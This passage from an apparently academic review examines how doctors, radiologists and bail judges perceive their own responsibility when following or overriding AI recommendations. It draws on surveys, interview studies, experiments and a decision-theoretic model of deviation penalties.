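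Patients add to the pressure on doctors to accept responsibility. Koshmanova and colleagues also spoke to 16 men with prostate cancer, who wanted an identifiable physician to answer for each decision. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." They were more willing to forgive a doctor's mistake than an AI's. The researchers acknowledge that the way they asked about responsibility may partly explain the heavy emphasis on physicians.

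### The Tübingen survey and vignettes

A study from the University of Tübingen in Germany, *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026), includes "responsibility" among its main measures, although what it measured is unclear. The researchers carried out a general survey and then a vignette study with different participants.

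The survey ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and included 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. It covered what they expected from AI, how important they thought it was, and how much it threatened their professional identity, meaning their sense of their own expertise, confidence and role. Students and clinicians had almost the same expectations for practical matters such as faster diagnosis, averaging 3.96 and 3.97 out of 5. Both groups were less hopeful about communication and relationships, averaging 3.16 and 3.12.

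Students nevertheless felt more threatened than clinicians, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Across both groups, the average threat score was 3.13 out of 5. Participants agreed most strongly that AI would force doctors to keep updating their skills (3.93). On average, they were neutral about whether legal or ethical problems with AI could damage their reputation (3.00) and slightly disagreed that AI would make medical expertise less special (2.82).

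Moldt and colleagues expected people with high hopes for AI to feel less threatened by it, but found no significant association. People who considered AI important in medicine had higher hopes for it (a correlation of 0.68), but they did not feel less threatened either. A doctor's enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor guide to whether she thinks it endangers her role. Students' greater unease may matter for how responsible they feel if doctors base that responsibility on their role, but the survey included no questions about responsibility.

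In the vignette study, 68 clinicians on a teaching course in Tübingen each read one of three cases in February and March 2025. Moldt and colleagues assigned the cases by the day of the month on which each clinician was born. The clinicians then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the situation in each case and the average ratings.

| Case | Clinicians | Situation | Explainability | Trustworthiness | Responsibility |
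| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watson | 24 | In intensive care, an AI with opaque reasoning recommends a treatment that departs from guidelines | 4.47 | 3.11 | 4.36 |
| Triage | 21 | In an emergency, a team must decide quickly while clinicians and the AI disagree | 3.92 | 3.21 | 4.16 |
| OncoGuide | 23 | A cancer doctor and patient decide together, with a personalised AI recommendation outside the guidelines | 4.54 | 3.33 | 4.45 |

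Explainability ratings were significantly lower in the triage case than in the other two. Responsibility ratings were high in all three cases and did not differ significantly, which might suggest that doctors' views of responsibility change little across very different situations.

That conclusion would be too strong. With so few clinicians per case, the study could reliably detect only large effects, in which the choice of case explained about 13% of the variation in ratings. It explained 3% of the variation in responsibility ratings. The cases also differed in specialty, time pressure and the patient's part in the decision, among other things, and any of these differences could have caused even the lower explainability rating in the triage case. The study also did not compare a doctor who followed the AI with one who overrode it, which is the comparison that would matter most here.

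The responsibility score is a weak measure. It averages answers to three statements, and those answers were barely correlated. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that researchers usually want above 0.7, was 0.35. Moldt and colleagues describe the statements as about the responsibility "of the AI system", and some of the statements used across the study concerned willingness to accept or follow a recommendation. A high score could reflect a belief that someone must be accountable or a readiness to use the tool under certain conditions, so it does not show that the clinicians would have felt responsible for the patient.

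The trade-off questions are more informative because each set two of the three qualities against each other. Clinicians mostly rejected putting trust ahead of explanation, with averages from 2.42 to 2.65, and mostly agreed with putting explanation ahead of trust, at 3.57 to 4.00. They were lukewarm about whether clear accountability reduces the need for transparency, at 3.10 to 3.52. This is consistent with what the Ghent physicians said about wanting to understand a case before taking responsibility for it. Clinicians still wanted an explanation when it was clear who was accountable, at least those interested enough in teaching to take the course.

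### What changed doctors' minds, and what they said changed them

Doctors who say "I make the decision" also assume that they can tell how much the advice influenced them. An American experiment on psychiatric decisions gives reason to doubt this. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, invited 10,000 doctors in family and internal medicine and analysed 420 complete responses, most or all from 2023. The doctors were not psychiatrists, but in the United States they often provide the first mental health care a patient receives.

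Each doctor read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The doctors first rated whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in the ADHD version, a formal assessment. They then read a short or long description of an AI tool called MedAssist, saw its recommendation, which the researchers had randomised, and said whether they would prescribe or refer. They also said whether they would have decided differently without the AI.

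"Treat" here means either a prescription or a referral. The table compares how many doctors made a final decision that differed from their first view with how many said the AI had changed their decision.

| First view of the patient | AI's advice | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not a good candidate | Treat | 66.7% | 26.7% |
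| Not a good candidate | Do not treat | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| Good candidate | Do not treat | 21.6% | 26.5% |
| Good candidate | Treat | 4.6% | 6.8% |

The first row shows that, of the doctors who had not considered the patient a good candidate, two thirds decided to treat her after the AI advised it, but only about a quarter said they would have decided differently without the advice. Even if everyone in that quarter had switched to treating, at least 60% of the doctors who switched did not attribute the change to the AI.

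Some of these changes may not have been real changes of mind, because the first question was whether the patient was a good candidate and the last was whether the doctor would prescribe or refer. Indeed, 18% of the doctors with a negative first view decided to treat even though the AI had agreed with them. A fairer test is to compare doctors with the same first view who received opposite advice. Among those with a negative view, advice to treat raised the rate of changed decisions by about 48 percentage points and the rate of acknowledged influence by about 21. The gap between the two is smaller than in the raw figures but still large, although the small group makes the estimates imprecise.

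Nothing similar happened when the AI advised against treating a patient whom the doctor had considered a good candidate. This advice raised the rate of changed decisions by about 17 points and the rate of acknowledged influence by about 20. More doctors in this group acknowledged an influence than changed their decision, so some must have said that they would have decided differently without the AI even though their decision matched their first view. This odd result suggests that the question did not measure influence very precisely.

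Ryan and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may explain the pattern. Declining a treatment that the software explicitly recommends may seem risky, and doctors who changed their minds may have wanted, consciously or not, to "cover their tracks". But the researchers did not ask the doctors about lawsuits. Doctors may also have responded to the software's certainty rather than to its recommendation to act, since the advice to treat always came with higher certainty than the advice not to treat. Kim's protocol for the experiment, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, described certainty as what would vary at this stage.

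The results make doctors' interview answers harder to interpret, though they do not show how responsible the doctors felt. A doctor who says she made the decision herself may sincerely believe it because she did not notice the AI's influence, or she may have noticed it and prefer not to admit it. The survey cannot distinguish between these cases.

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same 420 doctors, found that those who had used AI before or knew it well agreed more strongly that MedAssist had contributed to their decision, by about 0.3 on a five-point scale. Experience with AI could explain the difference, but the researchers did not assign it, so there could be other causes. Experienced users may have relied on the tool more, or they may have been more likely to notice or admit that they had. Doctors deciding on a prescription also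 reported relying slightly more on their own examination than those deciding on a referral, by about 0.15. The researchers had designed the prescription as the riskier choice, so doctors may rely more on their own judgement when a decision carries more risk. Like the students' ratings in Douer and Meyer's experiments, these answers concern how much the tool contributed, not how responsible the doctors felt.

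## How radiologists' responsibility changes with the job given to AI

Physicians who say they keep the final decision usually picture AI as an adviser. In radiology, software may also set the order in which doctors read scans, or report scans that no doctor reads. In a small Swedish survey, far fewer radiologists held their profession responsible for AI that reads scans alone than for AI used alongside a radiologist. The survey recorded opinions about who is responsible, not how responsible radiologists felt for particular scans.

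### Four jobs for AI

*Triage* means sorting the queue of scans. *Patient Views on the Use of AI for Chest X-Ray Assessment* describes its use at NHS Grampian in Scotland, where an AI tool read every chest X-ray and ranked it by risk, and a few radiologists urgently reported those it had identified as possible lung cancers. The radiologist may know the ranking before she opens the scan. She still writes and signs a full report, but the software has affected how long the patient waited for it.

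AI can also mark findings while the radiologist reads the images. According to Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, older tools, sold since the early 2000s, only mark a region, while most newer ones also grade how suspicious it is. The radiologist accepts or dismisses the marks and signs the report. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026), a review of research on AI and stress, reports that some hospitals store the marks permanently with the images. A mark that the radiologist dismissed therefore stays on file, and some radiologists now explain in the report why they disagreed with the software.

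AI used as a *second reader* replaces a colleague. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) explains that in Germany the two first read it independently. If either finds it suspicious, both join at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) models a programme in which one radiologist reads first, AI replaces the other, and another radiologist settles any disagreement. The first radiologist can reach her conclusion without seeing the AI's, and she is still responsible for her own reading. However, no colleague has looked at the scans on which she and the AI agree.

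Finally, AI can report alone. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, identifies normal chest X-rays with high confidence and removes them from the radiologist's worklist, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*. The radiologist does not see those X-rays or sign reports on them.

### Swedish radiologists on AI beside them and AI alone

Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2023), in *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, asked the same radiologists about two arrangements. In late 2021 they invited the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging to take an online survey, and 47 (44.8%) replied. Most had over ten years' experience in breast imaging, but 22 had never used AI in that work. Respondents rated how responsible each of several parties was for the assessments, on a scale from low to high with "uncertain" in the middle.

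Thirty-one of the 47 respondents (66%) held the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree when AI was used alongside human readers, but only six of the 47 (13%) did when AI read alone. Respondents held the healthcare provider and the developer responsible more often when AI read alone.

Eighteen respondents (38%) also held the AI system responsible to a high or somewhat high degree when it worked with radiologists, and 23 (49%) did when it worked alone. Another 14 were uncertain about the AI working alone. Since nobody can penalise software, those who held it responsible may have meant that it would have caused the error. One respondent thought that healthcare should probably take responsibility but added that "it is actually the AI-system and the AI-developer who should be accountable".

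Respondents were giving opinions about a role, not rating their own responsibility for scans they had read. The stand-alone arrangement was almost certainly hypothetical for them, since no company held European certification to report mammograms without a radiologist until 2026. Högberg and colleagues gave oversight as an example of what a radiologist might be responsible for in that arrangement. Most respondents apparently did not think that overseeing the software made a radiologist largely responsible for its assessments.

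Only two respondents wanted AI as a stand-alone reader. Twenty-one wanted it to replace one of two human readers, and 14 wanted it in addition to both. Högberg and colleagues take this low support for stand-alone reading as a sign that physicians do not want to give up responsibility for medical decisions. That may be true, but respondents had other reasons for caution. Twenty-two were uncertain whether AI performs worse on some groups or types of case, and several complained of false alarms. A radiologist who expects the software to miss cancers would oppose letting it read alone even if she were glad to have less responsibility.

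Working with AI may also add to radiologists' burden. One respondent described a doctor who disregards an AI finding that later proves to be cancer, a risk that would not exist without the software. The respondent expected radiologists to face this risk "all the time" because the software marks so much. This worry about the future is closer to expected blame or liability than to felt responsibility. Experiments with mock jurors have examined whether outsiders judge such a doctor more harshly.

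### What members of the European Society of Radiology expect

In two much larger surveys, which are easier to misread, members of the European Society of Radiology chose one answer to a question about "who will take the legal responsibility" for the output of AI systems in the next five to ten years. *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) reports the 2018 results, and *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to the same question six years later.

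| Who will take legal responsibility | 2018 (675 people) | 2024 (572 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Shared responsibility | 41.0% | 36.9% |
| Developers of AI | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Insurance companies | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Other physicians | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Other | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The 2018 and 2024 surveys are not good evidence that European radiologists came to accept more responsibility. The margins of error for the two years overlap, both for radiologists alone and for shared responsibility. Radiologists also fell from 94% of respondents in 2018 to 61% in 2024, when radiographers and more trainees took part. Response rates were only 2.8% in 2018 and 2.0% in 2024, so the respondents may not be typical of the society's members.

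The share of respondents using AI in their clinical work rose from 20% to 48% between the surveys, while answers about legal responsibility barely changed. It is unclear whether experience with AI affects those answers, because the two surveys did not follow the same people, and Zanardo and colleagues compared users with non-users on job prospects but not on responsibility.

The question also did not specify what job the AI was doing, although the Swedish answers depended heavily on this. A member who imagined AI marks on a mammogram and one who imagined a scan no radiologist had read could have given different answers even if they agreed about both cases. Nor did the question specify who would share the "shared responsibility". Codari and colleagues' summary says it would be shared with other professionals, while Parikh and Lexa describe the same answers as meaning that the radiologist and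 the manufacturer would share it. These two interpretations would have very different consequences for a radiologist facing a claim.

The summary by Zanardo and colleagues also changes the wording by leaving out "legal". It states that, according to 45% of respondents, radiologists will take responsibility for AI output that may influence clinical decisions. Respondents had only predicted who would be liable, but the summary makes their answer sound like a professional commitment.

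### Willingness to answer for AI's errors

Interviews come closer to measuring felt responsibility because radiologists can talk about themselves. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists at two hospitals, in Amsterdam and Zurich, about their trust in AI. All had experience with AI, for example in assessing lung nodules or detecting prostate lesions. For AI-related errors, nine were willing to take full responsibility, four were uncertain who should be accountable, and another four thought developers or producers should be, particularly where AI works without human supervision.

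That exception fits the Swedish results. Radiologists in both studies were more willing to hold the doctor responsible when a doctor had looked at the scan. The nine who accepted full responsibility were probably thinking of software they supervise, since 15 of the 18 wanted humans to keep overseeing it. Radiologists interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026) also thought AI could be used to read mammograms under human supervision.

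Still, being willing to take responsibility for a possible error is different from feeling responsible after one happens. The 18 interviewees had volunteered to talk about AI, and accepting responsibility is the answer professional guidance encourages.

Supervision may also become less thorough than these radiologists imagine. Seven worried that doctors would come to depend on very accurate AI, particularly when screening normal scans or working under time pressure. One disagreed, expecting to become more alert to catch the software's mistakes. Chupetlovska and colleagues point out that heavy workloads make AI attractive but also make superficial checks more likely. A radiologist could therefore accept full responsibility for a scan she had barely examined.

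One proposed remedy is to give radiologists and AI separate roles instead of having both do the same work. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar describes radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". In one version of the separation he and Eric Topol propose, AI clears normal results without a doctor. This would make it clearer who did what, but it would also increase the number of scans with no radiologist involved.

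### After AI began sorting the queue in Glasgow

The best evidence from a service already using triage comes from Scotland. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 staff in Greater Glasgow and Clyde before a tool called qXR began flagging chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer. At least five months after it started, they interviewed 14 of them again, including seven radiologists. A radiologist still read every scan that the software did not flag.

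Beforehand, liability was the main ethical and legal concern, and one radiologist said it was "making a few people feel slightly vulnerable". Some were wary at first of disagreeing with the software, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and came to believe that liability would be no more of a problem than it already was. They reasoned that qXR analysed one image in isolation, while they could consult the patient's history and earlier scans.

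These comments are about liability, but the reasoning is closely related to feeling that a decision is one's own. The radiologists felt able to disagree with the software because they had information and judgement that it lacked. Their experience also suggests that surveys done before a tool arrives may overstate how worried doctors will be once they have used it, at least while they still read every scan.

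The flags changed what some radiologists did. One said the software sometimes wrongly flagged the hilum (the area where airways and blood vessels enter the lung) as abnormal in young people. Without the AI, the radiologist would have reported those scans as normal, but instead saved them for a colleague to check. The account describes only behaviour, so the radiologist may have felt less responsible because the decision was shared, or more responsible for getting it right.

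Missing flags were harder to deal with. One radiologist had found several cancers that the software had missed, and three had no confidence that it could detect signs of lung cancer. Staff also feared that doctors might read unflagged scans complacently. If a radiologist then missed a tumour, her name would be on the report, even though the missing flag had contributed to the mistake.

### Where AI reports without a reader

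At least one clinic already routinely uses AI to report chest X-rays autonomously. According to Oxipit's *Knowledge hub*, radiologists at Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania, handle over 2,700 chest X-rays a month, and by June 2025 Oxipit's software was reporting up to 80% of the routine healthy ones by itself. That month Oxipit also announced a pilot of ChestLink at Norway's Vestre Viken hospital trust.

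Public statements by radiologists there reveal little about responsibility. In a case study published by Oxipit, Dr Pempe, a doctor at the Lithuanian clinic, recalls that some colleagues resisted the software because radiologists learn to trust their own judgement and thought they were already doing a great job. They became more willing to use it once it was part of their normal imaging system. A company is also unlikely to publish a case study that includes a radiologist's doubts about who answers for its product's mistakes.

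Breast screening is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Vara announced the first European certification for AI that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software does not class as clearly normal. The company's main study tested AI that supported two human readers, so it could not show how radiologists respond when the software reports alone. National guidelines will determine whether screening programmes adopt the new arrangement, which Vara does not expect to happen immediately.

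UK law still requires a human to sign the report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They see potential in autonomous reporting but note that nobody has settled who would be accountable for its errors. The instructions for existing products typically make the healthcare professional using the device responsible for every resulting decision, which is difficult to apply when no professional used the device for a scan. Some people would hold the manufacturer accountable, and others the hospital trust that chose to deploy the device.

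Existing rules generally assume that someone acted on the software's output. AuntMinnieEurope reported that Gleeson, speaking at a European radiology congress, warned doctors who act on an algorithm that "you will be responsible, not the company that developed it". In the United States, the radiologist is liable because a licensed physician must approve the AI's findings, according to an expert quoted by Medical Brief, but autonomous tools could change that. Both statements concern liability and leave open what a radiologist owes a patient whose scan was never sent to her.

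Many radiologists object to autonomous reporting for a different reason, which is that they doubt current AI can do it well enough. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reported that in an informal poll after a debate at a 2025 conference, 68.4% agreed that current AI was not accurate, reliable, trustworthy or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays alone. According to Klenske, the radiologist Saurabh Jha argued that chest X-rays should be fully automated because they are so common. The poll measured confidence in the technology, and someone who trusted it completely could still think a doctor should answer for the AI's reports.

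### Scans that no radiologist saw in time

Suppose triage software fails to flag a small tumour on a man's chest X-ray, so the scan waits three weeks before a radiologist opens it. She reports the tumour correctly, but the man's treatment starts late. She neither followed nor overrode a recommendation, because the delay had already happened by the time she saw the scan. She would find it hard to answer a survey question about responsibility for AI's "output", since she might feel responsible for the report but not for the wait.

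A Glasgow radiologist described a similar moment from before qXR arrived. When the radiologist found something suspicious on an X-ray that was already a couple of weeks old, "my heart would have sunk", because the patient might then wait another couple of weeks for a CT scan. The remark suggests that radiologists may care a great deal about delays they did not cause, although distress is different from responsibility.

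Some Glasgow patients thought that a missed flag would leave them no worse off than under the old system. But if the number of radiologists is fixed, each scan that moves forward delays those it passes, unless the software saves time elsewhere. The software may instead add work. One regular reader in Steel and colleagues' study estimated that checking its false alarms might cut the week's output from 1,500 reports to 1,400. The hospital that chose the software and the people who set its sensitivity therefore affect the wait for unflagged scans, although none of them has signed anything about this man.

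A mammogram cleared by AI is a harder case because no radiologist reads it afterwards. According to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a missed cancer may be found between screening rounds, or in the next round at a more advanced stage. A radiologist looking back at the earlier images might then see a tumour that she would probably have caught. Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility has no human reading to score in this case. Most of the Swedish respondents would not have held the radiologist largely responsible either.

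Parikh and Lexa expect a more painful experience. They argue that radiologists who give up control to stand-alone AI may suffer *moral injury*, lasting distress at having been part of something they believe was wrong, when they confront its misses and false alarms. They did not measure this, but it is compatible with the Swedish answers, because a radiologist might believe that the screening programme should answer for a missed cancer and still feel that she let the patient down by agreeing to let the AI work alone.

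Radiologists who oversee AI would be responsible for specific checks, but those checks would not cover every patient. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the scans that AI has called normal. If software clears 1,000 scans a month and a radiologist checks 50, any particular missed tumour has a 95% chance of being outside her sample, so she could do the check perfectly and never see it. Vara's monitoring system tracks measures such as cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. This may reveal a general decline, but in a programme that normally finds 60 cancers in 10,000 women, one missed cancer would only lower the total to 59.

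The most important decision may be where to set the threshold for calling a scan normal. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI detected over 99% of abnormal chest X-rays, but only with a threshold so cautious that it recognised 28% to 67% of the normal ones. A less cautious threshold would save radiologists more work but miss more disease. Whoever sets the threshold accepts in advance that the AI will miss disease in some patients, without knowing which ones. Surveys of radiologists who read scans do not show how responsible that person feels.

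Some of the radiologist's work would also pass to the doctor who ordered the scan. Under Nash and colleagues' proposal, that doctor could ask a radiologist to review an X-ray that AI had reported. They give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The AI may not take those symptoms into account, so a family doctor who receives a normal report would have to recognize that the patient might still need further imaging.

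## Why overriding an algorithm can feel more responsible than following it

If software reports a smoker's chest X-ray as normal and his family doctor orders a CT scan anyway, she is in effect overriding the software. If the scan finds nothing, she is still the one who ordered it. If she accepts the normal report and the man turns out to have cancer, the software was wrong too. Several ideas from psychology suggest that she would feel more responsible for a bad result after an override. But hardly any of the evidence comes from professionals rating their own responsibility, and some experiments have found the opposite.

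### Where the extra weight might come from

After a bad outcome, people tend to imagine how things could have gone differently. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued that an event seems abnormal when alternatives to it come easily to mind, and that abnormal causes provoke stronger emotions. Suppose a court usually follows its risk tool. A judge who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong can easily imagine having followed it, while a judge who follows it and turns out to be wrong will find it harder to imagine having overridden it.

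Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated some of the classic experiments behind this idea with 684 participants. In one scenario, a driver picks up a hitchhiker who robs him. As in the original experiment, participants expected the driver to feel more regret if he almost never picked up hitchhikers than if he often did. Kutscher and Feldman found a similar effect for a car accident. However, participants were judging a fictional person's regret, which differs from a professional's sense of responsibility for her own decision.

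People's sense of what is normal can also change quickly. Kahneman and Miller describe a diner who sees someone wince at the soup and is then unsurprised when another guest tastes it and stifles a cry. Similarly, a junior doctor's override may seem ordinary if a senior doctor openly overrode the software the week before.

Another possible source is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In a scenario by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, one investor loses out by switching shares and another by keeping the shares he had. Readers expect the one who switched to feel worse. Later research found a similar difference in judgements of responsibility.

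Overriding an algorithm can also mean doing nothing, however, as when software recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it. If she then misses a cancer, norm theory suggests that she would feel more responsible because she departed from the default, while omission bias suggests that she would feel less responsible because she did not act. In Ryan and colleagues' study, American doctors changed their minds far more often when software advised treatment than when it advised against it. This hints that departing from the advice may matter more than acting, but the doctors did not rate their responsibility.

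Professionals also tend to need a reason for overriding an algorithm, whereas few people ask a doctor why she agreed with the software. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* describes decision justification theory, which links self-blame to knowing that one decided badly, for example rashly or without good grounds. If the doctor overrode the software on a hunch and the result was bad, she has little to justify her decision. The theory implies that a careful override should hurt less than a careless one, but the evidence is mixed. Several studies found that people regretted a bad outcome less when they had decided carefully, but another found that having a good justification made no difference.

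Finally, when a judge follows a recommendation to release someone, the tool's designers and the colleagues who wrote the grid have contributed to the decision, but when she overrides it, she alone chose the outcome. *The psychology of volition* attributes to the philosopher Epicurus the view that people feel responsible because they sense that they caused an action and could have chosen another. Overriding a tool should strengthen the judge's sense of having caused the outcome, but it should not change her sense of having had a choice, since a judge who is free to override is equally free to follow.

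### A model of the cost of disagreeing

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a recommendation changes how bad a mistake is for the person who makes it. A designer sets the rule for issuing recommendations. A decision-maker, such as a judge, sees the recommendation *R* and has her own information, for example from a defendant's answers in court. She then chooses an action *A*, which is either risky (release) or safe (detain). The outcome *Y* is good if the defendant would behave well on release, and bad if he would miss court or commit a crime.

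The designer cares only about the harm from each kind of mistake, c_I or c_II. The judge also expects a deviation penalty, Δ_I or Δ_II, if she makes the mistake by overriding the tool.

| Mistake | Cost to the designer | Cost to a judge who overrode the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detaining someone who would have behaved well | c_I | c_I + Δ_I |
| Releasing someone who misses court or commits a crime | c_II | c_II + Δ_II |

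If *p* is the judge's estimate of the risk, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p × c_II, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Without a recommendation, she releases him if that costs no more than detaining him, which gives the threshold:

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

If the tool recommends release, the penalty makes wrongful detention more expensive and raises the threshold:

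p ≤ (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

If it recommends detention, the penalty makes a bad release more expensive and lowers the threshold:

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

A recommendation may also change *p*, because it contains information about the defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess consider that effect useful and the change in threshold a distortion. They prove that a judge follows the tool more often as the penalties grow, and that when the penalties are very large, she overrides it only if she is almost certain. Decisions can then be worse than they would have been without a recommendation, because the judge stops using what she knows. One remedy they propose is to withhold the recommendation when the algorithm's estimate leaves the most doubt about which action is right.

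The penalties might come from institutions. McLaughlin and Spiess give the examples of a doctor who has to defend an unusual treatment and a manager who hired someone against a screening test's recommendation. They expect the penalty to be larger for a risky decision that goes wrong than for an overly cautious one, since needless detentions rarely come to light.

They also derive the penalties from *loss aversion*, the psychological tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose the judge compares each result with what would have happened if she had followed the tool, and multiplies any loss by a factor λ greater than 1. She then chooses as if she faced penalties of Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II. This resembles the "if only" thinking in norm theory, with the recommended action as the alternative that comes to mind.

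The derivation implies that a judge who follows the tool feels no loss, however badly the case ends, because her result always matches the one she compares it with. That may be a reasonable simplification for predicting decisions, but it probably doesn't describe how anyone feels after releasing a man who then hurts somebody.

### The same release for opposite reasons

An invented bail case shows how the model works and why we can learn little about motives from decisions alone. Suppose wrongly detaining someone counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly releasing someone counts as a loss of 4. Without a recommendation, the judge releases defendants whose risk is at most 0.20.

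Now suppose the tool recommends release, and the judge expects a penalty of 0.5 if she overrides it and wrongly detains someone. The threshold rises to 1.5/5.5, or 0.27. Suppose instead that she expects no penalty for overriding, but less blame for a bad release if the tool recommended it. If this protection reduces the loss from a bad release by 1.5, the threshold rises to 1/3.5, or 0.29. McLaughlin and Spiess's equations contain only penalties, but the same calculation can easily include protection.

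| What the judge expects | Cost of wrongful detention | Cost of bad release | Highest risk she will release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Penalty for overriding a recommendation to release | 1.5 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Protection for following a recommendation to release | 1 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Penalty for overriding a recommendation to detain | 1 | 6 | 0.14 |

A researcher who saw only the judge's decisions could not tell whether she feared overriding the tool or felt safer following it. The thresholds of 0.27 and 0.29 differ only because of the numbers chosen. If the protection were worth 1.33 instead of 1.5, it would produce exactly the same threshold as the penalty.

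The two motives could still feel very different to the judge. Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 0.25. Without a recommendation she detains him, with an expected loss of 0.75. With the penalty, her expected loss from detaining him would be 1.13, so she releases him, with an expected loss of 1.00. With the protection, she releases him with an expected loss of 0.63. She makes the same decision in both cases, but the penalty leaves her worse off than she was without the recommendation, and the protection leaves her better off. Asking judges whether they would want the recommendation could help distinguish the motives, although they might want it just for its information.

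Felt responsibility is different from both of these consequences. A judge who expects no outside consequences might still override the algorithm reluctantly because she would blame herself if the decision turned out badly.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed burden for any override, such as having to write a justification, that applies whether or not the override turns out well. If the burden of overriding a recommendation to release is 0.5, the threshold for detaining rises to 1.5/5, or 0.30. If the burden of overriding a recommendation to detain is more than 1, the judge will detain someone she knows to be harmless, because the burden outweighs the loss she assigns to the mistake. Expected guilt could not lead her to do this in the main model, because the penalty there applies only if the override turns out to be wrong.

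### What doctors and judges do when they disagree

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how 38 physicians in London responded to advice that could harm a patient. Each physician treated six simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a mock ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI, and then chose again. In two of the six cases, the researchers had made the recommended dose dangerously high or low.

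The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. They would have either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe doses.

The physicians wanted a senior colleague's support, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves, in 40% of cases before they saw any advice. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice and fell to 36% after safe advice. Physicians who are about to override an AI may want someone else to share the decision, as we would expect if overriding made them feel exposed.

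But she may simply have been unsure. The unsafe advice contradicted what most physicians would have done, and a capable doctor might reasonably wonder what she had missed. Junior physicians asked for help more often than senior ones, 70% against 28%. This fits both explanations, because the junior physicians had less experience and perhaps less standing to disagree. Festor and colleagues recorded the physicians' confidence and agreement with the AI, but not how responsible they felt.

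The 19 physicians whose eye movements were tracked looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They did not look more often at its explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor, so if they felt a strong need for a reason to override the AI, they did not show it by gathering more evidence. The doses may have been so extreme that they needed no further evidence. A borderline recommendation would be a better test of whether doctors look for reasons to justify an override, since the doctor would have to rely more on her own judgement.

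Most physicians also stood by their decisions under mild social pressure. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds, and both agreed to let the unsafe dose go ahead.

Studies of courts examine real decisions, but they measure only behaviour. In Kentucky, where judges already had the risk predictions, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which Albright takes as consistent with a change in the consequences judges face for certain decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to normal soon afterwards.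 A larger penalty for overriding would produce this pattern, but so could voters' dislike of any bad release, whatever the tool recommended. In the invented case, raising the penalty for every bad release from 4 to 6 lowers the threshold to 0.14, exactly as the penalty for overriding does. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether judges also became stricter when the tool recommended release.

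Some judges override often despite any discomfort. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Under the model, judges who faced large penalties for mistaken overrides would probably have overridden only when almost certain. So the penalties may have been small, or the judges may have been certain but wrong. Someone who is sure of her reasons may feel comfortable overriding, at least until she learns the outcome.

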